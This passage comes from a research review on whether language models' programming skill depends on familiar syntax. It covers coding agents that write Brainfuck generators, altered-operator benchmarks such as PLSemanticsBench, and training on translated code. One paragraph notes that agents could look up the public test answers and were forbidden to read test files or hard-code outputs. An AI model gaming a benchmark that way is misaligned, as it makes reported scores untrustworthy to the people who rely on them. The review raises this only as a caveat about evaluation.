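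A program that fails to compile may therefore have more wrong with it than a typo, but the small gains don't prove that the algorithms were bad. Even when constrained decoding stops a model from calling a function that doesn't exist, the model still has to know which function to call instead.

Classifying failed programs by the repair they need, regardless of where they failed, could separate the explanations. An expert in the language would look for the smallest change that makes each program pass. If new function names or types are enough, the model lacked knowledge of the language. A missing pointer move would count as a slip, and only a program that needs a different plan would count as a bad algorithm. The expert would then check whether the same model had found a good plan for that problem in Python. If the model's reasoning depends on familiar syntax, there should be many problems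 for which its plan is right in Python but wrong in Racket or Haskell, even when it makes few mistakes in the language itself.

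## Does the gap close when models can run code and use a familiar language?

Programmers usually run their code as they write it, and in an awkward language they usually build tools to help. The prompted models, which solved at most 9 of the 80 problems in any esoteric language, had little chance to run their code and no chance to build tools, but coding agents can do both.

In the first version of EsoLang-Bench, in March 2026, Sharma and Chopra tested two agents. These were GPT-5.2 Codex, a much newer OpenAI model than the 2022 Codex, and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's software that gives a model a terminal and files to work with. GPT-5.2 Codex solved 11 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and Claude solved 10, each about twice as many as the best prompted model. In Befunge-98 each agent solved 7, fewer than GPT-5.2 had solved with plain feedback. GPT-5.2 Codex quickly solved problems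 that process text one character at a time, but consistently failed those that read or print decimal numbers.

Three months later, the same two researchers and Sushrut Thorat published *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. The best agent they tested solved 319 of 320 problems.

### Six agents in four languages

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra used the same 80 problems in Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace and Shakespeare. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through the problems in a fixed order in one session and kept its files from one problem to the next. It started with a reference card for the language and could run programs as often as it liked on inputs it made up. It then had three chances per problem to submit a program that passed all six tests, whose inputs and expected outputs it never saw.

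The three Claude models ran in Claude Code, the two GPT models in OpenAI's Codex tool, and Kimi K2.5 in a third-party tool called OpenCode. The table gives the number of problems each agent solved out of 80:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
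| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |

The team ran every session three times, and the results never differed by more than two problems. The choice of software also made little difference, as GPT-5.4 and Opus solved only one or two fewer problems per language in OpenCode.

Three agents solved every Whitespace problem, while prompted models had solved none. Agents can write code to generate the language's invisible characters instead of typing them directly. Before its first problem, Opus wrote an 84-line program that turns readable commands such as `push` and `add` into the right spaces, tabs and line breaks, after which ordinary programming skill was enough to solve the problems.

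Scores on mainstream benchmarks predicted these results poorly, so being good at Python is evidently not enough to do well on these tests. On LiveCodeBench's contest problems, Kimi K2.5 scored 83.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 84.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, all six models scored within 7 points of one another.

GPT-5.4's scores in these four languages leave later models almost no room to improve. Sharma and Chopra scheduled a first refresh of the benchmark for 1 November 2026, with at least 40 new private problems and new runs of every model. Private problems would also fix a weakness in the agent results. The six tests for each of the 80 problems are in a public dataset, so they stay hidden only if an agent cannot or does not look them up. The agents' instructions prohibited reading test files or hard-coding answers.

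### A program that writes Brainfuck

Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. The shortest, which copies a line of input, had five characters, the same length as the standard loop `,[.,]`. The fourth problem was to add two integers, which can be negative or have several digits. Opus's handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed the hidden tests. Opus then wrote a Python library that generates Brainfuck code, and the resulting program of 24,500 characters passed all six tests.

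This is metaprogramming, and the core of such a library is short. Here is a simplified version:

```python
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code = ""
        self.pos = 0                      # where the pointer is

    def goto(self, cell):
        step = cell - self.pos
        self.code += ">" * step if step > 0 else "<" * -step
        self.pos = cell

    def move(self, src, dst):             # empty src into dst
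        self.goto(src); self.code += "[-"
        self.goto(dst); self.code += "+"
        self.goto(src); self.code += "]"
```

Calling `move(0, 2)` produces `[->>+<<]`, the loop that breaks if a model leaves out the last `<`. The generator can't leave it out, because Python tracks the pointer and calculates how many steps to take. The agent can also name cells and build larger operations from smaller ones. To get past the limit of 255 per cell, Opus's library stored each number as a sign and a row of decimal digits, one per cell, so that it could add numbers with carrying. The agents had failed to handle decimal numbers in March, but Opus now had a general solution, which it reused for the rest of the session.

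GPT-5.4 built a library with much the same structure. The instructions didn't suggest that either agent write a generator. The software accepted programs in esoteric languages whether the agent wrote them directly or produced them with a generator.

There is some doubt about how Opus came to switch. In extracts from what the paper describes as a separate, less restricted run, Opus started on a generator as soon as it saw the addition problem, and its first generated program failed because it could not handle large or negative numbers. Both accounts end with a successful program of exactly 24,500 characters, so they may describe the same session. If so, the failed attempt may not have been handwritten. Either way, Opus needed both a generator and a proper way to represent numbers.

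### Without the generator

To measure how much the generators helped, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra made the two best agents write the esoteric code themselves. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 problems to 29, and Opus from 64 to 27. Their Befunge-98 scores also fell by tens of percentage points. The researchers did not run this test in Whitespace or Shakespeare, reasoning that agents can often write those programs directly. That is doubtful for Whitespace, because they write in an appendix that ordinary text editing tends to corrupt Whitespace programs and that a generator has to produce them.

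Part of the fall may come from weaker testing, because the restriction took away more than generators. To enforce it, the team removed the agents' shell, the tool for running commands. Without a shell, an agent can't use Python to check its arithmetic or to try a program on a hundred inputs at once. Agents also normally run and submit their programs from the shell, so the team must have given them another way to do this, which may have been clumsier.

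Even so, 29 is far more than any prompted model solved. Only 20 of the 80 problems are Easy, so at least nine of the 29 came from the harder tiers, where prompted models had solved none. The drop to zero after the Easy tier was therefore not a fixed limit on what models can write in Brainfuck.

The familiar language doesn't have to be Python. When the team restricted GPT-5.4 to writing generators in JavaScript, it solved 77 Brainfuck problems. With Rust it solved 79, the same number as with Python. Opus solved 63 with JavaScript but 55 with Rust. All three are widely used languages that these models know well, and the team did not test a rare one.

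### Advice compared with working code

A weaker agent may fail in Brainfuck because it never thinks of writing a generator, or because it can't build one that works. To test this, the team gave three agents help in two forms. The first was written advice, drawn mainly from Opus's successful session, to "treat Python as a compiler", store numbers as decimal digits, test widely, and fix the generator instead of patching its output. The second added working code to the advice. For Brainfuck, this was a library with functions for laying out cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solutions to the problems.

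| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | Advice | Advice and code | Befunge-98: no help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice barely helped any model, while the code brought Sonnet level with Opus in Brainfuck. The library has functions for arithmetic but doesn't show how to find a greatest common divisor or sort a list, so Sonnet must already have had algorithms for the 52 extra problems it solved and lacked only a reliable way to write them in Brainfuck.

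Haiku hardly improved. A lack of algorithms does not explain this either, because Haiku had solved 65 of the same problems in Whitespace. Weaker agents that tried to follow the advice typically wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck, but the program produced faulty code or the agent went back to patching the output by hand. Part of their difficulty was therefore in writing a good Python program, even though Python was the language they knew best.

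The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain. The only code the team supplied for that language was a small simulator written in Python, and the agents could already run Befunge programs as often as they liked. Yet GPT-5.4 mini solved 64 problems with the simulator, up from 15 with advice alone. The simulator's source code may have served as a manual, since it shows exactly what each command does to the stack. If so, GPT-5.4 mini had lacked knowledge of the language that the reference card did not provide.

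More chances to run code did not make up for a poor approach. The team also limited agents to 3, 5, 15 or 30 runs per problem. Opus solved more problems in both languages as the limit rose, but Sonnet did so only in Befunge-98. Haiku stayed near the bottom even with unlimited runs. A model can learn a language from error messages, as the missing-knowledge account predicts, but evidently only if it can make use of them. Opus also solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used, because it needed few tokens for each new problem once it had a working library.

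### GPT-5.4 under four conditions

Published scores for GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck range from almost nothing to almost everything:

| What the model could do | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read the documentation and answer once | 2 | 2.5% |
| Revise up to five times with interpreter feedback | 5 | 6.2% |
| Work as an agent, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 | 36% |
| Work as an agent, free to write generators | 79 | 99% |

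Scores rise by 4 points with feedback, 30 with working as an agent and 63 with the familiar language, but these gains can't be credited to those additions alone because the conditions differ in many other ways. The two lowest scores come from Sharma and Chopra's revised benchmark paper, and some of its figures seem to date from runs with the older GPT-5.2. Part of the jump to 36% may therefore come from using a better model.

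The agents were also allowed to do more work. A prompted model could use up to 32,000 tokens per answer, whereas an agent could use 32,000 per turn, with no limit on turns. The agent also kept its notes and programs from earlier problems, while a prompted model started each problem from scratch. The agents' task was harder in one respect, because they had to write their own tests, whereas the feedback condition showed prompted models the actual tests, including the expected output.

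The increase from 36% to 99% is the most informative, because the model, the problems and the scoring stayed the same. The two conditions differ only in the generator and the loss of the shell.

### Familiar languages as a check or a stepping stone

Brainfuck is an extreme case, but researchers have also used familiar languages to help models write in ordinary low-resource languages. In *CodeChemist*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used Python only to check the answers. For a task in Lua, the model writes ten Lua programs and ten test inputs. If the programs all behave the same way and have a similar structure, the system picks one by majority vote. Otherwise, the model also writes ten Python programs for the task. The system runs them on the same inputs, treats the most common output for each input as correct, and picks the Lua program that matches the most of these outputs.

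| Model and benchmark | Lua, one attempt | Lua, majority vote | Lua, CodeChemist | Python, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, HumanEval | 34.1% | 45.3% | 57.8% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, HumanEval | 78.0% | 81.4% | 82.6% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, HumanEval | 82.1% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, Ag-LiveCodeBench-X | 21.5% | 30.7% | 33.1% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Ag-LiveCodeBench-X | 36.5% | 47.3% | 50.5% | 70.1% |

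The method also raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the contest problems from 12.3% to 21.8% in R and from 31.1% to 37.3% in Julia. It works with other pairs of languages. With C++ programs as the check, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's HumanEval score in Rust rose from 74.2% to 80.8%.

For the larger models, most of the gain in Lua came from choosing among ten attempts. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14 points on the contest problems, nearly 11 of which came from a majority vote among its Lua programs, without using Python. The comparison with Python also gives Lua an advantage, because the Python scores come from single attempts and would presumably rise with ten.

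CodeChemist never translates or repairs code, so every program it picks is one the model wrote in Lua from the task description. The higher scores therefore show that these models could already solve more problems in Lua than they do in one attempt, though not reliably. If a model's reasoning worked only in Python, it would have written no correct Lua programs for CodeChemist to pick.

Wang and colleagues also report that, on HumanEval, the smallest Qwen model failed in Lua on 91% of the problems it got wrong in Python, compared with about 66% of all problems. One would expect this if the two languages draw on the same problem-solving ability. The corresponding figure for the contest problems was 97%, but this is little evidence of a link, since the model failed 97% of all the contest problems in Lua.

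Moumoula and colleagues built a system that turns to a familiar language when a direct attempt in the target language fails. It translates the familiar-language solution only if that solution passes all the tests, and a last stage repairs programs that still fail. On MBPP, the system raised GPT-4.1-mini's score in Rust from 68.1% to 86.2%. Some of the gain comes from fixing faulty test code and letting the model correct its errors, rather than from changing languages. When the team switched off individual stages, they found that repair was enough for easier tasks, but that using another language mattered more for harder tasks and for languages in which the model was weaker.

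For many target languages, Python was not the best language for a model to write a solution in before translating it. Moumoula and colleagues ranked languages by how often each model solved problems in them and how often it then translated correct solutions into the target. How easily a program translates depends on the pair of languages, as well as on how well the model knows the first one.

Working through a familiar language helps less if the model can hardly write the target language. After all stages, GPT-4.1-mini still solved only 47% of the LeetCode problems in Erlang, against 83% in Python. In many of these cases it had a correct program in a familiar language to work from, but it still had to write the Erlang itself. A generator avoids this problem because ordinary software produces the code in the target language. SPEAC, an earlier system that Moumoula and colleagues describe, applied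 the same idea to very rare languages. The model writes in a restricted version of a language that suits it, and a compiler translates the result into the target language. Researchers had to design the restricted language and the compiler for each target by hand, whereas Opus and GPT-5.4 built their own during the session.

### Past the unfamiliar syntax, or back to a familiar one?

Arguably, GPT-5.4 overcame Brainfuck's syntax by reasoning. To write a correct generator, it had to know exactly what each command does, design a memory layout, and work out decimal addition from single steps. In the session extracts, Opus also adapted its algorithms to the language. A programmer would normally test whether one string is a rotation of another by doubling the first string and searching for the second inside it. Opus considered this, decided that searching would be too hard in Brainfuck, and compared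 the strings at every possible offset instead. This change suggests that Opus could do more than replay Python solutions.

The opposite reading is that the agents succeeded by avoiding Brainfuck. They wrote each algorithm in Python, with named variables and functions, and used a few small routines to handle the Brainfuck. When they had to write Brainfuck throughout, GPT-5.4 failed 50 of the 79 problems it had otherwise solved.

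Missing knowledge of the language can't easily account for that loss, because the same model writes generators that produce correct Brainfuck for every operation it needs. The remaining explanations are that its reasoning depends on familiar syntax or that writing Brainfuck by hand is intrinsically difficult. The length of the programs strongly supports the second. Handwritten programs can be much shorter than generated ones, but they are still long, and one mistake can break them. People stopped writing machine code by hand for similar reasons, and a programmer's use of a compiler isn't evidence that she can't reason about what the machine does.

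Writing a generator lets an agent use a familiar notation and leave the counting to the computer. An experimenter could separate these two benefits by making agents write their generators in a language they know less well, such as Racket. If GPT-5.4 still solved nearly all the problems, the help with counting would be what matters. If its score fell back towards 29, familiarity would matter too. The existing comparison of Python, JavaScript and Rust can't settle this because all three are familiar.

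Shakespeare comes closest to testing whether agents can write an unfamiliar language without a generator. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra report that strong agents could write it directly and did not mainly rely on generators, and GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems. The notation is unfamiliar. The agents' reference card forbids plain numbers, so to give a character the value 72, a programmer might write "the sum of a big big big big big big cat and a big big big cat", in which each "big" doubles the value of the cat. But the language has variables, arithmetic and commands for reading and printing whole numbers, so a program needs far less bookkeeping than in Brainfuck. This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can carry out its algorithms in an unfamiliar notation when the language does not also require thousands of tiny steps. The evidence would be stronger if the team had counted the handwritten programs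 or forbidden generators in Shakespeare as well.

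## Can models follow new rules when familiar symbols change meaning?

Esoteric languages differ from Python in notation, commands and program length, so a model can fail in them for several reasons. Changing what familiar symbols mean makes the cause of a failure clearer, because the program stays simple and the prompt gives all the rules. A wrong answer is then unlikely to result from missing knowledge or the difficulty of the task.

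### Early tests with altered Python

Two groups tested this on models from 2023. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues told models to work in a language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from one instead of zero. GPT-4 and the other models did clearly worse than in ordinary Python, both at writing programs and at predicting what programs would output, though they didn't fail completely.

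In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone and colleagues swapped the names of Python's built-in functions with a line such as `len, print = print, len`. After that line, a program has to call `print` to get the length of a list. The models favoured code that ignored the swap, and in some model families the larger models were more confident in the wrong code.

### One assignment under three sets of rules

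Thimmaiah and colleagues went further and supplied a formal definition of a whole language. The programs in their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, are in C\*, a small C-like language with whole-number variables, arithmetic, `if`, `while` and little else. Curly braces mark its blocks, so a model doesn't have to work out a program's structure from indentation, as it would in Python. The prompt defines C\* with 78 small-step rules, each covering one tiny step of execution. This is the rule for adding two numbers:

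```
      v3 = v1 + v2
-------------------------
 ⟨v1 + v2, σ, χ⟩  →  v3
```

When the condition above the line holds, the program can take the step below it, so the expression `v1 + v2` becomes the sum, `v3`. The σ stands for the current values of the variables and the χ for the loops in progress. Other rules look up variables and store results. Here is the assignment `x = (a + b)` when `a` is 10 and `b` is 3:

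| Step | Standard rules | Swapped operators | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `x = (a + b)` | `x = (a + b)` | `x = (a ★ b)` |
| Look up `a` | `x = (10 + b)` | `x = (10 + b)` | `x = (10 ★ b)` |
| Look up `b` | `x = (10 + 3)` | `x = (10 + 3)` | `x = (10 ★ 3)` |
| Apply the operator's rule | `x = 13` | `x = 7` | `x = 13` |
| Store the result | `x` holds 13 | `x` holds 7 | `x` holds 13 |

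In the swapped version, the rule for `+` has a minus sign above the line. The team swapped six pairs of operators, including times with divide, less-than with greater-than, and "and" with "or". In the unknown-symbol version, letters from the script of Caucasian Albanian, an extinct language, replace the operators and also keywords such as `while`. (The star in the table stands in for one of these letters, and the real version replaces the equals sign too.)

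Comparing the two versions can show why a model fails. Worse results with swapped operators suggest that the operators' usual meanings interfere with applying the new rules. Worse results with unknown symbols suggest that the model depends on familiar symbols.

A model could also fail because it can't read this kind of notation. To check, the team asked models to match rules with English descriptions, choosing from five similar options. Most models scored nearly 100% under all three versions. The two weakest scored only about 80% to 90% when they had to pick the small-step rule that matched a description.

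### Tasks, programs and models

In the main task, the model predicts the final value of every variable in a program. The second task gives it a single statement and asks it to list the rules that apply, in order. The statements are chosen or trimmed so that the variables hardly change and the model has little to keep track of. The third task asks for an execution trace with every rule and the value of every variable after each step. An answer counts only if it is entirely correct.

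The benchmark has three sets of programs:

| Programs | Number | Median length | Median steps to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted by hand from C++ solutions | 162 | 19 lines | 20 |
| Translated from C++ by a language model | 165 | 106 lines | 180 |
| Generated at random | 165 | 794 lines | 190 |

The hand-adapted programs come from public collections such as HumanEval, MBPP and LeetCode. The team replaced the programs' variable names with random strings so that a name like `maxIter` wouldn't reveal a program's purpose.

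The 11 models date from 2024 and 2025. Seven are reasoning models, and the other four answered both directly and with an instruction to reason step by step. None could run code. Thimmaiah and colleagues report that accuracy was as high as 90% under standard rules, fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when symbols changed meaning and on more complex programs, and was at most 35% on full traces.

### Swapped symbols do more damage than unknown ones

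The results for individual models are more extreme than that summary. The table shows the percentage of hand-adapted programs for which each model got every final value right. The team also wrote the rules in a second format, K, using 36 coarser rules. Addition, for example, takes one rule in K and three in the small-step format.

| Model | Small-step: standard | Swapped | Unknown | K: standard | Swapped | Unknown |
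|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 65 | 3 | 27 | 78 | 2 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 77 | 2 | 48 | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Swapping the meanings of familiar operators lowered scores more than using unknown symbols did, even though the unknown-symbol version replaced more symbols. This held for every model in the study except Gemini 2.5 Pro with the K rules. Interference from the operators' usual meanings is therefore a better explanation than a need for familiar symbols. Reasoning step by step didn't help the weaker models with swapped operators. It more than doubled Llama's score under standard rules, but with swapped operators Llama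 got only 2% or 3% right, slightly less than when it answered directly.

The three strongest models scored between 95% and 100% with unknown symbols and small-step rules. If their reasoning had depended on familiar operators and keywords, these scores should have been much lower. C\* keeps C's braces, brackets and semicolons, so the notation wasn't entirely new. But unknown symbols are a better test of rule-following than the standard condition, in which a model can rely on its knowledge of C instead of the rules. GPT-5-mini scored 100% in the standard condition even with no rules in the prompt.

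With the same programs and the same symbol swaps, QwQ scored 71% when the rules were in the K format and 7% when they were in the small-step format. It could evidently override the old meanings most of the time with the K rules, so the 7% score doesn't reflect a fixed inability to do so. o3-mini, by contrast, did better with the small-step rules.

Occasional slips add up here too. If running a program involves ten swapped operators, GPT-5-mini would score 79% by misreading only about one operator in 40. A model that scores 3% would be misreading about three in ten, which is more than an occasional lapse. A person told to read `+` as minus would probably score closer to GPT-5-mini than to Llama.

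Rare letters could lower scores simply because a tokenizer may split each one into several tokens, which makes the prompt longer and harder to process. The team therefore repeated the unknown-symbol test on GPT-4o-mini with symbols that each take one token. Its score with small-step rules fell from 8.4% to 7.0% when it answered directly, and from 21.8% to 19.3% when it reasoned step by step, so tokenization was evidently not the main problem for this model. The team didn't repeat the check on a stronger model. They also don't explain why the step-by-step scores in this check were lower than those in the main results.

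### Longer programs and full traces

Even the best models did worse with changed rules as the programs became more complex. These are the percentages for small-step rules:

| Programs | GPT-5-mini: standard | Swapped | Unknown | Gemini 2.5 Pro: standard | Swapped | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted by hand | 100 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Translated | 95 | 65 | 90 | 94 | 87 | 93 |
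| Generated at random | 55 | 17 | 23 | 69 | 39 | 47 |

Swapping operators lowered Gemini's score by one point on the short programs, seven on the translated ones and 30 on the random ones. So its near-perfect score on short programs doesn't mean it could follow the new rules indefinitely. But even under standard rules, when the operators kept their usual meanings, it scored 30 points lower on the random programs than on the short ones. On the random programs, the number of assignments carried out was usually the best predictor of failure.

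All-or-nothing scoring makes the decline look steeper than it is. On the random programs with swapped operators, Gemini got 71% of the variables right on average, but it got every variable right in only 39% of the programs.

The results for full traces are even less informative about changed meanings. Only four models got any traces right. Gemini had the highest score, 35% with swapped operators and 35% with unknown symbols, but it scored only 32% under standard rules, so its difficulty was writing out every step correctly.

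The swap usually lowered scores less when models only had to list the rules for one statement than when they had to predict final values. With small-step rules, o3-mini lost 8 points on the listing task and 37 on the prediction task, while GPT-5-mini gained 1 point on the first and lost 21 on the second. This is consistent with errors building up over a run. The listing task may also be easier to do without understanding the new meanings, because a model can often find the right rule by looking for the same symbol in the list. But o3-mini lost 28 points on this task with the K rules, so familiar meanings can interfere even in a single statement.

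### Predicting only whether a program will fail

Most of the same team then designed a task that required models to write much less. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a C\* program would run or stop with an error and, if it would stop, which rule it broke. They took 491 valid programs from the first benchmark and made five faulty copies of each. The faults were a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, and the use of an undeclared variable.

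They tested only open models. These are the results of the three strongest on the hand-adapted programs, with small-step rules:

| Model | Standard | Swapped | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 98% | 71% | 88% |
| Ministral 3 14B, step by step | 99% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, step by step | 97% | 78% | 68% |

DeepSeek-Qwen 32B had predicted the right final values for only 3% of these programs under the same swapped rules. It scored 71% here, which might mean it could follow the new rules as long as it didn't have to calculate much.

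The design of the task suggests a less favorable explanation. The swap affects only one of the five faults, division by zero, which now appears in the program as something like `3045 * 0`. A model that keeps the old meanings would treat this as harmless multiplication. Programs with this fault make up a sixth of the total, so a model that missed all of them and made no other new mistakes would lose about 17 points. The three strongest models lost between 18 and 27 points across both rule formats. Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap, and two of these models most often erred by passing a faulty program as valid. The losses are therefore consistent with almost complete failure on the one fault that depended on the new meanings.

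This may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree about unknown symbols. Across all the models in the second study, the median loss was 32 points with unknown symbols and 19 with swapped ones, the reverse of the earlier pattern. But unknown symbols changed the appearance of four of the five faults, including `break` and `continue`, while the swap changed only one, so the larger loss doesn't show that unfamiliar symbols are harder to handle than familiar ones with new meanings.

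The scoring also requires the exact rule number. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen correctly identified a remainder after division by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, so its answer counted as wrong.

### Small changes to familiar programs

Models can also rely on familiar patterns in whole programs. A model that has seen thousands of binary searches may predict what a binary search normally returns, even when the one in the prompt is different. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, tested this in Python without changing what any symbol means. They made one small change to each program, such as `<` to `<=` or 1 to 0, and kept only changes that altered the output. They counted how often a model gave the original program's output for the altered one.

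The team used common list functions written by GPT-4o, such as sorts and searches, as well as unusual list programs that they generated at random from a small set of operations:

| Model | Common, original | Common, altered | Gave the original's answer | Random, original | Random, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B (2023) | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 100% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
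| QwQ 32B (2025) | 100% | 95.7% | 3.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| o3-mini (2025) | 100% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% |

DeepSeek-Coder gave the familiar answer for more than half of the altered functions. The alterations did not change its score on the random programs, which had no familiar answer. By early 2025, reasoning models had almost stopped giving familiar answers to altered functions.

Yang and colleagues also showed models the original and altered versions of a program and asked which one they were more confident about. For a common function, o3-mini chose the original 97% of the time, but when it chose the altered version, it always predicted the output correctly. A model can therefore prefer familiar code without needing it to predict outputs correctly.

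Both this study and PLSemanticsBench tested QwQ and o3-mini. o3-mini was nearly perfect on the altered functions, but got only 41% to 63% of the short C\* programs right when operators were swapped. QwQ scored 96% on the altered functions and as little as 7% with swapped operators. It is evidently easier for these models to read a program carefully, instead of recalling what similar programs do, than to set aside what `+` means. That isn't surprising, since programs in the training data vary constantly, while `+` between two numbers nearly always means addition.

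### Made-up rules with no old meaning

If models struggle only because they have learned other meanings for the symbols, they should do well with symbols that never had a meaning. *RELIC*, by Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), tests this with made-up grammars, which are lists of rules for building strings. For example, the rules S → A B, A → x and B → y allow the string "x y" but not "y x". The model gets a grammar and a string of arbitrary symbols such as `t59`, and has to decide whether the grammar can produce the string. The 200 grammars have up to about 500 rules that combine symbols, and the strings have up to 50 symbols.

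Guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best with 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 mini with 63.4% and o4-mini with 59.2%. Most models did well with small grammars and short strings, but all of them fell to around chance on the largest grammars.

The written reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models helps to explain why. With short strings, the models often searched the rules properly for a way to build the string. As the strings got longer, they increasingly guessed from features such as length. Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify these answers and checked a sample of its judgements by hand. They also found that models used fewer tokens on the longest strings than on moderately long ones, although a correct method needs far more. The reasoning of o3 and o4-mini was hidden, but their token use also fell on the longest strings, so the researchers infer that these models had started to guess too.

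This task is harder in one respect than running a C\* program, which always has one next step. A grammar may offer many ways to build a string, and the model has to search through them. Still, the results show that models from early 2025 could fail badly at applying supplied rules even when no familiar meaning could mislead them. The same difficulty probably explains some of the losses on long programs in PLSemanticsBench.

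### Understanding a rule and keeping track

Across the studies, models often fail when they have to apply many supplied rules, and they fail more as the task gets longer. In the studies that compare models of different strength, the strongest reasoning models are much less likely to fall back on the symbols' familiar meanings. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost as well on short programs with swapped operators as on the normal versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both date from 2025, and none of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The low scores of Llama and GPT-4o-mini are now mainly of historical interest.

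The swapped-operator results are the best evidence so far for the strict claim that reasoning is bound to syntax. Although most models could match the new rules to plain descriptions, many still used the old meanings. But the same models usually did much better with unfamiliar symbols. If a model can run a program written with symbols it has hardly ever seen, its reasoning isn't tied to the usual ones. The problem is that models keep applying the meanings they learned for particular symbols, so a rare language causes it only where it gives a familiar symbol a new meaning.

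To predict a program's result without tools, a model also has to track every variable through every pass of a loop, and losing one value makes the answer wrong even if the model understood all the rules. Programmers rarely do this in their heads. A coding agent could write a small interpreter for the changed rules, much as agents wrote generators for Brainfuck, and let the computer track the variables. If the interpreter gave the right answers, the agent must have understood the rules.

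The newer studies also only ask models to read programs or check strings, while the claim about syntax mainly concerns finding an algorithm and writing it down. A model could misread `+` while tracing a program and still be able to write a program that sorts a list in a language where `+` means minus. The 2023 studies asked models to write code under changed meanings, but those models are long out of date.

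## How much does training data in the new language restore?

Training a model on code in a rare language tests what it was missing. If a small amount of Racket code brings a model close to its Python score, the model must have learned the algorithms already, because a few thousand files are hardly enough to learn them from. If the score stays well below the Python score, the model still lacks something that the Racket code didn't supply.

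Both halves of this argument have a weakness. New training data can teach algorithms along with the language, especially when it consists of solved exercises that resemble the benchmark. A score that stays low may only mean that the model needed more training code in the new language. So it matters what the new data contains and whether the same content would also have helped in Python.

### Changing the mix of languages

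Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution*, trained models from scratch on 14 languages. They trained some models on the languages in their natural proportions and others on a balanced mix. The balanced mix gave each language an equal share of the training until its code ran out, and limited how often any file could repeat. They tested the models with BabelCode, their tool for translating benchmarks. On HumanEval, they measured how often at least one of 100 programs passed.

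| Model size | Change in seven low-resource languages | Change in seven high-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +112% | −15% |
| 2 billion | +68% | −14% |
| 4 billion | +19% | −9% |

These are relative changes, so a rise from 5% to 10% would count as +100%. Models of the same size differed only in their training data mix, so the intrinsic difficulty of the low-resource languages can't explain the gains in them.

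When the training data included less code in the high-resource languages, the models' programs in those languages compiled and ran about as often as before but passed fewer tests. Models, at least ones this small, evidently learn more than grammar from code in a language.

Repeating old code helped much less than adding new code. In the low-resource languages, the average program passed 5.1% of a problem's tests after natural training and 9.5% after balanced training without repeats. Allowing each file to appear twice raised this only to 10.5%. Orlanski and colleagues doubted that the models had gained a deep understanding of these languages. The gains grew with model size only in translating standard algorithms from another language, a task they thought required mainly a surface-level understanding of the target language.

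### Turning tested Python into Racket

If new code is what helps, a rare language has a problem, because there is little more of it to collect. Cassano and colleagues therefore made their own. Their method, MultiPL-T, converts Python functions into training examples in another language:

1. **Select.** Filters reduced the 22.3 million Python functions in The Stack to 432,361. These had a description, returned a value, used only Python's standard library and looked finished. The filters also removed exact matches with benchmark problems.
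2. **Test.** A version of StarCoder with extra Python training wrote tests for each function. The team kept 133,168 functions whose tests passed and exercised at least 90% of the lines.
3. **Translate the tests.** The MultiPL-E compilers converted each function's first line and tests into the target language.
4. **Translate the function.** StarCoderBase saw the description, the new first line and the original Python code, and wrote 50 candidate translations (100 for OCaml).
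5. **Filter.** The team kept translations that passed every test and removed near-duplicates, which left between 37,592 functions in R and 48,194 in Lua.

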